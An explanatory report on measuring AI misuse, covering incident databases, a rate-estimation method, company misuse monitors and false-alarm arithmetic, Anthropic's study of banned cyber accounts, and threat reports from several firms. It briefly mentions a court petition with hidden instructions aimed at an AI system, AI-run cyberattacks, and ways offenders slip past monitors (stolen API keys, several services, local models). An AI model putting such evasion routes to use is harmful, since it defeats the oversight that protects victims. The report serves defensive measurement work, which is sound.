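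These records have the biases described earlier. Two studies that use the records list these biases among their limitations: *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares 1,901 incidents with companies' filings to the US securities regulator, and *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which examines 1,331 incidents involving children. Mengesha and colleagues treat such biases as a reason to adjust the counts rather than discard them. How well adjustment can work depends partly on how the two main collections turn news into entries.

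### How news becomes an entry

People make most of the decisions in the AI Incident Database. Volunteers submit news articles, court filings and social media posts, and editors decide whether a submission describes a distinct incident. The editors' guide counts any "alleged harm or near harm event" involving an AI system, so a foiled fraud can qualify. When Mengesha and colleagues examined the database in spring 2026, it had received 5,866 submissions, and 123 named contributors had supplied 84% of them. Most of these contributors appear to submit articles they come across, although some run keyword searches or read foreign-language news in translation.

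The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, runs the other collection, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, almost entirely by software. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the process:

1. A news platform called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those that cover the same event. The monitor retrieves the groups that involve AI, about 1,000 a day.
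2. A small language model discards groups that look irrelevant. A larger one labels each remaining group an incident, if harm occurred, or a hazard, if harm could plausibly follow.
3. The models repeat the exercise on the individual articles, and the most common label wins.
4. Another model writes a title, a summary and details such as the country and type of harm, using three articles from different outlets.
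5. Software finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and a model decides whether the new event belongs with any of them.

The monitor adds articles to an event for four days after the event first appears. The OECD chose this period to capture the peak of media coverage and acknowledges that the software will probably file later articles as separate events.

The two approaches produce collections of very different sizes. On 21 September 2026, the front page of the AI Incident Database showed incident numbers up to 1697 and report numbers up to 7977. A later page, *Chatbot developers*, includes incident 1783. OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* grew by about 25 entries a day, from about 17,629 in mid-September to about 19,660 in early December, when it had roughly eleven times as many entries as the 1783 incidents implied by that later page.

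Much of the difference has nothing to do with misuse. The OECD entries for 5 December include a case of misuse in which a South Korean student cheated in exams with a hidden camera and AI. They also include a speech by the head of MI6 and an investor's warning about human extinction, both of which the software classified as hazards. Because the monitor's total includes such entries, it does not measure misuse alone.

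### One event, several entries

On 4 December 2026, the OECD monitor twice recorded a fall in the price of Bitcoin to below $50,000 amid fears that AI might break its cryptography. The entries were titled "AI and Quantum Computing Fears Trigger Bitcoin Market Crash" and "AI-Driven Cryptography Fears Trigger Bitcoin Sell-Off". The step that merges similar entries missed them, although they had the same date, the same price and much the same cause.

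Duplicates are likely to be worse for crimes, because news outlets cover the same crime again at each arrest, charge and verdict. If a deepfake fraud is reported in March, leads to an arrest in June and goes to trial in November, the four-day window could result in three entries for it.

Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for cases in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm among US users. The search returned 8 matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025, nearly a tenfold rise. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

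One entry can also represent thousands of events. The same search of the AI Incident Database found twelve matching entries for 2025, which the software estimated to represent between 10,014 and 110,025 harmful conversations. Two entries accounted for almost all of these conversations, and one of the two was based on an OpenAI statement about how many users showed signs of suicidal thinking. The researchers think a database's count is a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm, even with some double counting, because so many cases are missing.

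Editors' interests affect the counts too. Atherton, who writes the database's roundups, saw reports of AI-generated videos around Kosovo's election, then searched the local press and worked backwards. Of the 148 incidents the database added between May and July 2026, 25 concerned political manipulation. Judging by their titles, 14 of those came from Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. The search found cases that foreign media had largely ignored, but it also more than doubled the count of political manipulation incidents. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs.

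Analysts need to know when an event happened, not just when it entered the database. Incident 1690 in the AI Incident Database concerns a Kansas police lieutenant who used a network of licence-plate cameras to track his estranged wife. A local television station reported the case in October 2022, but the database didn't add it until September 2026.

Entries also tend to include little detail about how the misuse worked. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) regard media reports as a limited source on the details of an incident, so they studied how people and companies responded instead. Only 48 of the 962 incidents they examined were tagged with a response from a developer, deployer or other party.

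### Adjusting for the volume of news

The OECD adjusts for media attention by dividing its incident count by the number of AI-related events in the news. TIME reported in January 2026 that reports of malicious actors using AI had risen eightfold since 2022. That month, a conference presentation by the OECD (2026) showed that incidents of all kinds were rising in number but stable as a share of AI events. On the monitor's website, however, the OECD describes the share as falling.

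This calculation removes part of the effect of a surge in interest, but its denominator measures press coverage of AI rather than how much AI is used. Suppose the press covers 1,000 AI events in a month, of which ten are incidents. If a stock-market slump then doubles that total while incidents rise to 15, the share falls from 1% to 0.75%, even though incidents have risen by half. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) compares 14 themes in a similar way and describes the results as trends in coverage.

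Changes in public attention may also both raise and lower the number of reports. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents that includes an index of incidents, notes that growing interest in AI brings in more reports, while individual cases become less newsworthy as AI becomes routine. Its authors suspect that the second effect is much larger. If so, counts of press reports would understate growth in established scams such as voice cloning, while a new kind of scam might still make the news.

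### From entries to a rate

Mengesha and colleagues try to estimate harm and exposure directly, using databases as one source among several. An analyst begins with a monitoring question that specifies the subject, the opportunity for harm, the risk event and the timeframe: "Among [subject] that [opportunity], how many [risk event] per [timeframe]?" For the missing-pet scam, the question could be "Among US pet owners who advertise a missing animal online, how many pay a scammer who sends an AI-generated picture, per calendar year?"

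A precise question keeps the analyst from changing the definition halfway through. If a search finds many partial matches and few full ones, the question is probably too narrow. But somebody has to think of the question first, so analysts cannot use the method to discover a new kind of misuse, as its developers acknowledge. People still have to read individual entries to find one. Atherton's summer list, for example, includes ransomware that a language model reportedly ran and a Brazilian court petition with hidden instructions meant to manipulate an AI system.

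The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods, and uses the best available of four tiers of evidence for each:

- *Tier 1* is direct measurement from an authoritative source, such as the crash reports that US regulators require from operators of self-driving cars.
- *Tier 2* combines partial sources into an estimate. Incident databases supply a minimum for harm, since the true figure cannot be lower than the number of recorded cases.
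- *Tier 3* relies on experts to give a plausible range.
- *Tier 4* is abstention. It applies when the experts cannot agree or their range spans more than a factor of 100.

Dividing harm by exposure in each period gives a rate. The question then falls into one of four categories, which the researchers call trajectories, depending on whether the rate and exposure are each rising or falling. The weaker of the two estimates, harm or exposure, determines the confidence in the result.

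| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per exposure rising | Escalating: act urgently | Concentrating: protect those still exposed |
| Harm per exposure falling | Mitigating: keep monitoring | Receding: continue current measures |

If the analyst can't establish either direction, the question is "unclassifiable". The categories show only the direction of change. A mitigating trend can coincide with a large and growing number of victims, and comparing two annual totals hides any spike that reverses within a year.

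Since the estimates may be badly wrong, the analyst gives each one an uncertainty factor, *u*. A factor of 2 means that the true value probably lies between half and twice the estimate. A computer then repeatedly draws possible values for each of the four quantities, harm and exposure in both periods, from this distribution:

value = estimate × e^(σZ), where σ = ln(*u*) / 1.96

*Z* is a random number from the standard normal distribution, and dividing by 1.96 puts 95% of the draws within the stated range. For every set of draws, the computer calculates the change in the rate:

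change in rate = ln(harm₂ / harm₁) − ln(exposure₂ / exposure₁)

A negative result means the rate fell. Changes smaller than about 5% count as flat. The output is a weight for each trajectory, so a reader can see how easily the answer might have been different.

The method takes only an hour or two per question. In a survey of 44 people who work on AI risk, 42 said they would use its results on a dashboard if they could trust them.

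### The method applied to chatbots and self-harm

The earlier estimate for chatbots and self-harm shows how the steps fit together. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The researchers applied this percentage to an estimate of US users of all chatbots, which grew from 34 million a week in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. This produced the figures of 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

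They then estimated how often chatbots responded badly. From OpenAI's tests of successive models, they inferred that 60% of responses were undesirable until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. Dividing harmful conversations by all conversations on the subject gives the rate:

2024: 2.4 million / 4 million = 0.60

2025: 4 million / 12 million = 0.33

The second rate is 56% of the first. (The paper inverts the division, printing it as 3/1.7, but gives a roughly correct answer of 0.55.) The trajectory is mitigating because exposure is rising while the rate is falling.

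The simulation used an uncertainty factor of 2 for harm and 1.5 for exposure. The rate falls in about 82% of draws and rises in about 14%. The researchers subtract the second figure from the first, so that conflicting results count as ignorance, and divide the remaining 68% in proportion to the two figures. This gives weights of roughly 59% for mitigating and 10% for escalating, with the rest unclassifiable. The 59% weight is therefore more cautious than the 82% share of draws in which the rate falls.

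A bigger concern is that the whole decline comes from OpenAI's grading of its own newer models. The 2024 rate of 0.60 is just the assumed share of bad responses. OpenAI also ran its tests on challenging conversations, so they probably overstate how often chatbots respond badly in ordinary ones. The AI Incident Database contributed only a handful of individual cases and a few broad estimates, too few to change a figure in the millions much. Outsiders did useful work with public data here, but their result depended on data that OpenAI had chosen to publish.

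Compulsory reports support a firmer conclusion. For self-driving cars, US regulators recorded 537 relevant crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, while the estimated distance driven rose from 57 million to 187 million miles. Crashes per mile fell by about 42%, about as much as the self-harm rate. But the crash count was reliable enough to use an uncertainty factor of 1.1, which put the weight on mitigating at 91%.

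### How well a language model sorts reports

Searching the database by hand for every question would be slow, so the researchers used Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model from 2024. By default, the model receives each entry's title, description and alleged parties, but not the underlying articles. It assesses whether the subject and the risk event match the question, and estimates how many cases of harm the entry represents. If either period has fewer than three full matches, the software does not report a trend from the database. The software can also exclude the latest three months to allow for late reports.

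To test the sorter, three people rated a sample of entries on injuries from autonomous vehicles, and four rated a sample on chatbots. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

| Average kappa | Vehicles: model and human | Vehicles: two humans | Chatbots: model and human | Chatbots: two humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
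| Full match | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| Subject | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| Risk event | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.87 |

Agreement between the model and people was slightly higher than agreement among people on whether an entry is a full match, which is the decision that determines the count. The model was noticeably worse than people at recognising the risk event in the vehicle cases.

The test was small, and the researchers call it a sanity check. Each average for the model comes from three or four pairs of raters, and the researchers ran only one model, once. In one chatbot pair, the model and the human agreed perfectly, which made the researchers suspect that the rater had seen the model's labels. Neither question concerned misuse. Sorting reports of misuse would also require judging whether somebody intended harm and whether AI was involved.

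Other evidence on sorting is mixed. Mylius spot-checked an earlier tool's severity ratings and found that about 20% differed from a human's by one or two points. MIT's *Harm Taxonomy* page, part of the tracker that grew out of that work, reports that the current classifier agrees with an expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other. Models have improved a great deal since 2024, so sorting is unlikely to be the main obstacle for long, but even a better classifier could not find cases that no journalist covered.

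### Attacks on large financial firms

The method has much more trouble with deliberate harm. For example, Mengesha and colleagues tried to estimate how many financial firms suffer data breaches each year, among those with at least 1,000 employees that face AI-enabled cyberattacks. They compared the year to October 2024 with the year to October 2025 to match the periods covered by Verizon's annual report on data breaches.

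The databases were of little use. The AI Incident Database had one matching entry for the first year and two for the second, both below the software's minimum of three. The OECD monitor had three matching entries for the first year and four for the second. Verizon's report draws on far more material, from law enforcement, insurers, forensic firms and its own investigators, but its figures conflict.

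| Confirmed breaches in finance and insurance | Year to October 2024 | Year to October 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms known to have 1,000 or more employees | 117 | 50 | −57% |
| Firms of unknown size | 648 | 892 | +38% |
| Whole sector | 927 | 1,300 | +40% |

The researchers attribute the fall at large firms mostly to noise and to changes in which organisations gave Verizon data. Verizon did not know the size of the firm in about 70% of the sector's breaches. If all of those firms were large, the figure would be 765 in the first year and 942 in the second, so even within Verizon's own records the number could have risen or fallen.

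Large firms also appear to report selectively. Confirmed breaches made up about 87% of their recorded security incidents in the first year and 96% in the second, compared with 28% and 34% across the sector. The researchers doubt that these percentages reflect how often attacks succeed. Large institutions must disclose breaches, so they investigate them thoroughly and bring in outside help, but they probably handle failed attacks internally.

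None of these figures separates attacks that used AI from those that did not. The researchers defined an AI-enabled attack as one in which the attacker used AI for any supporting purpose, and they assumed that this covers practically all sophisticated attacks on the sector. The assumption is plausible for 2025, but it means the figures measure cybercrime in general rather than AI misuse. It may also hide a trend. If attackers had used AI in 20% of the sector's breaches in the first year and 80% in the second, AI-enabled breaches would have risen more than fivefold, from about 185 to 1,040, rather than by the 40% that the assumption implies.

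Exposure was even harder to estimate, because it should include every attack, including those that failed or went unnoticed, and no source comes close to recording them all. The researchers could estimate that attackers might target 1,500 to 2,500 firms worldwide, but that figure doesn't show how many attacks each firm faces.

The table below combines the two breach trends with three invented changes in the number of attacks to show how much depends on that missing number.

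| Change in attacks | Using breaches at large firms (117 to 50) | Using breaches in the whole sector (927 to 1,300) |
|---|---|---|
| Down 20% | Breach rate × 0.53: receding | Breach rate × 1.75: concentrating |
| Up 20% | Breach rate × 0.36: mitigating | Breach rate × 1.17: escalating |
| Doubled | Breach rate × 0.21: mitigating | Breach rate × 0.70: mitigating |

All four trajectories are possible. The researchers think attacks probably increased, which would rule out the top row, but banks would still not know whether their defences were improving or failing. The researchers therefore abstain, because any other answer would be a guess.

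### Data that would repair the estimate

The method is hard to apply to deliberate harm because nobody records attackers' attempts the way a self-driving car's miles are recorded, whether or not it crashes. The researchers argue that even a crude estimate of how many people or firms attackers targeted would be useful.

Financial firms report incidents and breaches directly to government authorities, and the researchers suggest that those authorities may already hold enough data to classify the trend. A fixed panel of firms would be better still. If the same 50 banks recorded every detected attack each year, successful or not, changes in Verizon's contributors would no longer affect the results. Suppose the panel recorded 20,000 attacks and 40 breaches in one year, then 60,000 attacks and 60 breaches in the next. Breaches would have risen by half, but the breach rate would have fallen from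 two per thousand attacks to one, which would suggest that defences were improving.

The panel would still miss attacks that no bank detected, and its members would need a common test for whether an attacker had used AI. That test is probably the hardest part for anyone outside the AI companies to supply, because a bank can examine a fraudulent email but can't see the conversation in which a model wrote it. The company that runs the model can see that conversation if the attacker used a hosted model.

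## The case for measuring misuse from AI companies' own records

A company that hosts a chatbot can have a record of a fraudster's first request, the drafts that followed and any refusals. Before the victim loses any money, only the company and the fraudster have evidence of the misuse.

Suppose 400 accounts ask a chatbot in March to write messages impersonating a bank, and the model refuses all but 20. In April, 900 accounts ask, and the model again refuses all but 20. The police and the press can see at most the frauds that each month's 20 accounts go on to commit, so to them nothing appears to have changed. The company can see that attempts have more than doubled, while the share that succeeded has fallen from 5% to 2.2%. It also knows how many people used the chatbot each month, which Mengesha and colleagues had to estimate from market-share data.

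### From a flag to a published case

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has described most of the steps between a suspicious conversation and a published case. Automated classifiers check conversations for signs of prohibited use. The company's threat intelligence team investigates suspicious accounts, using public and internal information about known groups. The company can then warn the user or suspend or close the account, and banned users can appeal. It describes a few cases in public reports and shares some with authorities or other firms.

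AI companies report misuse to the authorities most routinely when it involves child abuse images. The July edition of Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 15,079 reports to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in six months. About 84% came from matching files against known images, and 13% from a classifier that looks for new ones. Offenders may mostly upload known images, but these are also much easier to detect. For most other misuse, there is no list of known examples to match against, and companies largely use their own judgement about whether to warn the authorities.

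### Searching for patterns that nobody has defined

A classifier looks for whatever its designers had in mind, so it can easily miss a new kind of misuse. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024) describes a tool that searches without a predefined target. It uses Claude in four steps:

1. Extract features of each conversation, such as its topic, language and length.
2. Group similar conversations.
3. Give each group a title and a summary that leave out private details.
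4. Arrange the groups in a hierarchy that analysts can browse.

Analysts normally see only the groups. If a group's title suggests prohibited activity, authorised safety staff can identify the accounts behind it and review them individually. In September 2024 the tool exposed a network of automated accounts producing spam to manipulate search engines. The coordination between accounts broke the company's rules, although no single conversation did.

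Clio and the existing classifiers broadly agreed on which groups were concerning, with a correlation of 0.71. Their disagreements helped Anthropic find errors. The classifiers had missed some prohibited content in translation requests, and had wrongly flagged job seekers asking for advice on their own CVs and Dungeons & Dragons players discussing combat statistics. Anthropic renamed Clio to Anthropic Insights in August 2026. It has also run a pilot in which three outside research groups designed their own studies of aggregate usage.

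Many users would still object to a company analysing what they tell a chatbot about their health or their marriage, even if no employee reads it. Summaries can also leak personal information. *CanaryBench* (2026), a test of such leaks, gives the example of a summary that links an email address to questions about the side effects of anxiety medication. People who fear exposure may stop asking for help. *CanaryBench* suggests that companies consider adding random noise to the statistics they publish, a technique called differential privacy, so that nobody can tell whether a figure includes a particular person's data.

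These protections make early detection harder. Anthropic's tool hides groups with too few users or conversations. If the minimum were 50 accounts, a new fraud involving 12 accounts would not appear. Random noise has a similar effect. Noise that typically shifts a count by about ten barely changes a count of 40,000 but makes a count of three meaningless. Aggregate summaries are therefore good for measuring exposure and established misuse, but someone has to examine individual accounts to find the first few cases of anything new. The least intrusive arrangement is probably to publish only protected totals and let a small team see individual accounts, with every search logged so that outsiders can audit it.

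### False alarms among a million accounts

Even that team can read only a tiny fraction of conversations, so it depends on automated flags. Suppose a service has a million accounts, 100 of which belong to misusers. Its monitor flags 90% of the misusers' accounts (its sensitivity) and ignores 99.9% of the innocent ones (its specificity).

| | Misusers | Innocent users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | about 1,000 | about 1,090 |
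| Not flagged | 10 | about 998,900 | about 998,910 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Positive predictive value = 90 / 1,090 ≈ 8%

A company that banned every flagged account would ban 11 innocent users for each misuser. If it published the number of flags as a measure of misuse, it would overstate the problem elevenfold. Raising sensitivity to 100% would increase the positive predictive value only to 9%, but raising specificity to 99.99% would increase it to 47%. When misuse is rare, reducing false alarms is usually more useful than catching the last few misusers.

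Human review greatly reduces false positives. If investigators recognise 90% of the flagged misusers and mistake 1% of the flagged innocent users for misusers, they confirm 81 misusers and about 10 innocent users, so 89% of confirmed cases are correct. At half an hour per account, reviewing every flagged account would take one person about 14 weeks.

If only five people used a new technique, the monitor would flag four or five of them along with the same 1,000 innocent users, so fewer than one flag in 200 would be correct. Checking for missed cases is even harder. In the original example, ten misusers remain among nearly a million unflagged accounts, and a random check of 1,000 of those accounts would have only about a 1% chance of finding any of them.

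### The study of 832 banned accounts

In June 2026 Anthropic published *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), an analysis of 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The analysis includes only accounts with enough detail to identify the attackers' techniques, so it doesn't cover every account the company banned for such activity.

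The company summarised each account's activity, extracted the techniques from the summary and matched them to MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods. ATT&CK sorts techniques under 14 tactics, which range from researching a target to causing the final damage. The mapping produced 13,873 observations, covering 482 techniques and all 14 tactics.

Most accounts used Claude to prepare attacks. About 560 accounts, or 67% of the sample, used it to develop malware, while only 54, or 6.5%, used it to move through a network they had already broken into. Those 54 had an average risk score of 56.4 out of 100, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample.

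The risk score adds three components: how threatening the actor is, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential impact. Security analysts traditionally multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so a zero for any of them makes the total zero. Under that method, someone who had built working malware but had no known victim would score zero. Adding the components gives that person a score above zero, which is useful for early warning, although the score does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

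The share of accounts that scored medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second, while the number of techniques in a typical account stayed at 16. Technical skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of the score. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) adds that the least skilled actors used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. The company concludes that AI now carries out advanced stages of an attack for people who could not have managed them alone.

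The mapping also showed that ATT&CK had no category for using an AI agent to link the stages of an attack with little human input. Attackers did this in a state-sponsored espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in November 2025. The campaign received the maximum score of 100, yet it used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts. The agent set it apart, so analysts who recorded only ATT&CK codes would have missed what was new about it.

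### What the sample can show about a trend

The 22.6-point rise, from 33.5% to 56.1%, is too large to be random sampling variation. If the two halves contained similar numbers of accounts, chance would typically shift the difference by about three percentage points.

Selection is a much bigger concern. The sample contained about 50 higher-risk accounts for every 100 low-risk ones in the first half, and about 128 in the second. Selection alone could explain this rise if the company became about two and a half times as likely to detect and document a higher-risk account, relative to a low-risk one. This is quite possible. A new monitor for activity inside victims' networks could have had that effect. So could the discovery of the espionage campaign in the second half, which may have prompted investigators to look for similar cases. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have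 contributed.

The score could also have risen because Claude improved. One component measures the model's contribution, so the same person making the same request could score higher after a model upgrade. That would be a real increase in danger, but it wouldn't mean that more dangerous people were using Claude.

The study is good evidence that some kinds of misuse occur, such as unskilled people using AI deep inside a victim's network. It is weaker evidence of how fast they are becoming more common. Its claim that the number of actors using AI for cyber operations is growing is based on shares of a selected sample, which cannot show whether the number itself is growing.

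A better design would need fewer accounts. Each month, the company could draw 50 accounts at random from all its bans for cyber activity and score them using the same criteria each time. After a year it would have 300 accounts from each half of the year, enough to estimate each share to within about six percentage points. The sample would still miss misusers the company never detected, but investigators' choice of well-documented cases would no longer affect the trend.

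Anthropic also gave some of its results to Verizon for Verizon's 2026 data breach report. If the two companies could link banned accounts to individual breaches, they would begin to learn which attacks used AI. The estimate for financial firms failed because that information was missing.

### Threat reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google

Companies also publish individual cases. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), released in September, covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They fall into seven areas: hacking, influence campaigns, surveillance, fraud, biology, conventional weapons and distillation (covertly extracting a model's capabilities to train a rival). Anthropic warns that these are the most notable and novel cases and "aren't typical misuse".

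Reports like this are useful for identifying new categories of misuse. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) reports that Anthropic documented six cases of people using Claude to write software for conventional weapons, which the company described as a new form of misuse. Anthropic also presented five cases of biological research that could support weapons development. The people involved were working scientists, and Anthropic did not claim that they meant harm. Even a company that has the whole conversation may be unable to tell what the user intended.

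Apart from one distillation case, none of the operations involved Anthropic's most capable models, Fable and Mythos. Anthropic says the safeguards on these models greatly reduce their ability to perform harmful cyber tasks. But the lack of other cases could also reflect low use or missed misuse, and readers can't rule these out without knowing how many people used the models and how well the monitors worked on them.

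OpenAI tends to publish shorter reports on one or two operations. In June 2026, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* described two clusters of accounts, probably from China, that tried to influence American arguments over technology policy. In August the company banned accounts linked to romance and investment fraud in Cambodia, as TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* reported. In October, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* covered one Russian and one Iranian influence campaign. The Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that local employees who apparently did not know whom they worked for produced much of the centre's published research without AI. ChatGPT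 logs alone would therefore have given a poor picture of that operation.

Google also has evidence from the victims' side. The May edition of its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) drew on records from its Gemini models, its own research, and the work of Mandiant, a Google unit that investigates breaches for clients. In November, Google reported what its analysts believe is the first cyberattack that AI ran from start to finish. Otto (2026) reports in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that the evidence included comments in the attackers' code and victim data on one of their servers. This independent evidence supports Anthropic's finding that attacks are becoming more autonomous, but not the size of the increase.

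### Why totals of bans mislead

Anthropic publishes the number of accounts it bans every six months. The 2024 figure comes from its *Platform Security* (2025), and the two 2025 figures come from its *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) and the January 2026 edition of the same report.

| Period | Banned accounts |
|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | 1.1 million |
| January to June 2025 | 690,000 |
| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million |
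| January to June 2026 | 11.4 million |

Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods, but misuse almost certainly did not rise as much. The total includes people who broke the terms of service or used Claude from an unsupported region. One operation can also account for thousands of bans. According to The Next Web, Anthropic said the Chinese developer Moonshot AI used 5,380 fraudulent accounts in a single distillation campaign. A larger share of the bans may also have been mistakes, since Anthropic reversed about 4% of appealed bans in late 2024 and about 11% in early 2026.

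Since counts depend heavily on detection effort, a company needs a way to separate better detection from more misuse. It could keep its old monitor running for a while after introducing a new one. Suppose the old monitor leads to 1,000 confirmed cases in March and 1,100 in April, while the new one leads to 3,000 in April. Misuse of the kind the old monitor catches has risen by about 10%, and most of the remaining difference comes from better detection. The comparison becomes less reliable once offenders learn to evade the old monitor, but even a few months of overlap would make the published totals much easier to interpret.

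A ban also doesn't show that harm occurred. Most of the influence operations that Anthropic caught drew little or no authentic engagement before the company stopped them. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an elaborate operation, built around a fake think tank, that seems to have reached relatively small audiences. This matters less for early warning than for measuring damage, because a failed attempt may be the first sign of a method that later works. Companies should record attempts and impact separately. OpenAI already rates influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far they spread beyond their original audience.

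OpenAI's use of that scale also shows how much discretion companies have over what they publish. OpenAI described one operation that spread false claims about ChatGPT's handling of user data, even though it rated the operation in the scale's lowest category. It had a reason to publish the case, because the campaign resembled earlier ones against firms in strategic industries. But the target was OpenAI itself, and readers can't tell how many equally small operations against other targets the company left out.

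A standard set of figures would reduce this discretion. Each company could publish how many accounts were active, flagged, reviewed, confirmed and referred for each type of misuse, and an outside auditor could check the figures against the company's records. Companies could still choose which cases to describe, but they could not leave a type of misuse out of the totals without breaking the rules.

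### Misuse spread across several services

No company sees everything an offender does. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that threat activity is seldom limited to one platform, and not always to one AI model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a probably Russian influence operation that used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently intended for other companies' video models. OpenAI could see the prompts, and another company might have seen the videos. Adding the two companies' totals would count the operation twice if both banned an account, and would miss it if the part each company saw looked harmless.

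Stolen access can also hide who is responsible for misuse. In one case, Anthropic found that an attacker had used an API key (a credential that lets software use a model) for about three weeks after stealing it during an intrusion. Records of that activity would at first have pointed to the key's rightful owner.

Companies can fill some of these gaps by sharing information. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have signed an agreement through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to exchange information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities. But according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), it is unclear how the companies implement and use the agreement. It covers risks to national security and public safety, so it probably excludes most ordinary fraud.

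### Models that leave no company record

Sharing records between companies does not help if no company has a record of the misuse. This happens when an offender privately runs an open-weight model, whose files the developer has published.

A surveillance case in Anthropic's September report shows how hosted and local models can be used together. The company assessed that a consultant working with Mali's state intelligence service had used Claude to build a system that monitored roughly 25 million SIM cards. The finished system ran on local models on its owner's premises, so banning the consultant's account did not affect it. Anthropic's records showed how the system was built but not how it was used. The automated attack Google reported also combined leading commercial models with locally hosted ones. Company records may therefore capture part of an operation as long as offenders find hosted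 models more useful for some of the work.

In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) summarise a memo on New York's RAISE Act for Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab. They argue that open-weight models make it harder for developers to observe incidents, so reporting should cover the whole AI deployment supply chain. They also want regulators to judge risk by a system's autonomy, its setting and the tools it can use, because thresholds based on training computation cannot account for agents. In support, they cite a June 2026 demonstration by University of Toronto researchers that publicly available local models could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads.

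Reporting across the supply chain would recover some of the missing evidence. Cloud providers that host open-weight models may have logs, as may firms that build agents on those models. Matias and Zhang also call for common reporting standards and infrastructure that makes reporting cheaper, which would matter most to small firms without a threat intelligence team.

When an offender runs a model on their own computer, investigators have to rely on what the offender leaves behind or does to victims. They can count these consequences whatever model the offender used. Google, for example, counted 22 software flaws in August 2026 that attackers had exploited before the vendors knew about them, compared with an average of eight a month in 2025. But such a count does not show which attackers used AI, how many others tried and failed, or how many people ran the same models harmlessly. Download counts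 are a poor substitute for that last figure, since a downloaded copy may never run or may answer a million requests.

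## What should count as a case

Investigators who have only an intruder's code and a victim's logs can seldom prove that AI was involved, so the case definition has to settle whether events with partial evidence count. A broad definition that includes them picks up the first cases of a new misuse, along with many events that turn out to be something else. If the definition requires proof, the counts contain few false positives but arrive late and miss many real cases.

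Existing definitions range from the AI Incident Database's, which includes near misses, to those in American state laws, which mostly require grave harm. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* does not require harm. Before releasing a frontier system, a developer would write a "national security case". It would then have to report, within 24 hours of discovery, any event that weakens a claim in that document. A single conversation in which a model gave useful weapons advice could qualify even if nobody was hurt.

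### How epidemiologists grade cases

Health agencies rarely settle for a single yes-or-no test. CDC's *Lesson 6*, a training text on outbreak investigation, describes a case definition as a standard set of criteria for deciding whether a person has the condition, often limited to a time, a place and a group of people. Because early diagnoses are uncertain, investigators usually create several grades. The text reproduces the Pan American Health Organization's grades for meningococcal disease:

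- *Suspected*: sudden fever with at least one other sign, such as a stiff neck or a characteristic rash.
- *Probable*: a suspected case with cloudy spinal fluid, or with a link to a confirmed case during an epidemic.
- *Confirmed*: a suspected or probable case with a positive laboratory test.

A patient may move up a grade when the test results come back, or stay at "probable" permanently because the test was too expensive. Not every patient needs a test. When diarrhoea spreads on a cruise ship, American investigators usually test a few passengers and presume that others with matching symptoms have the same infection.

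Investigators also revise the criteria as they learn more. In 1989 doctors noticed a new illness with severe muscle pain and a high count of eosinophils, a type of white blood cell. Officials first required at least 2,000 of these cells per cubic millimetre of blood and no other known cause. They later lowered the minimum to 1,000 but also required muscle pain bad enough to limit daily life. In CDC's exercise with seven patients, both versions yield four cases, so the totals alone don't reveal the change. The revision drops a patient without disabling pain and adds one whose count was 1,670.

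Investigators can tighten or loosen a case definition as they learn more. They often start with loose criteria to learn how far a problem extends, then tighten them to test hypotheses about its cause. For a newly recognised disease, they may start with strict criteria so that everyone they study has it. The definitions of AIDS and SARS started out strict and grew broader once there were laboratory tests.

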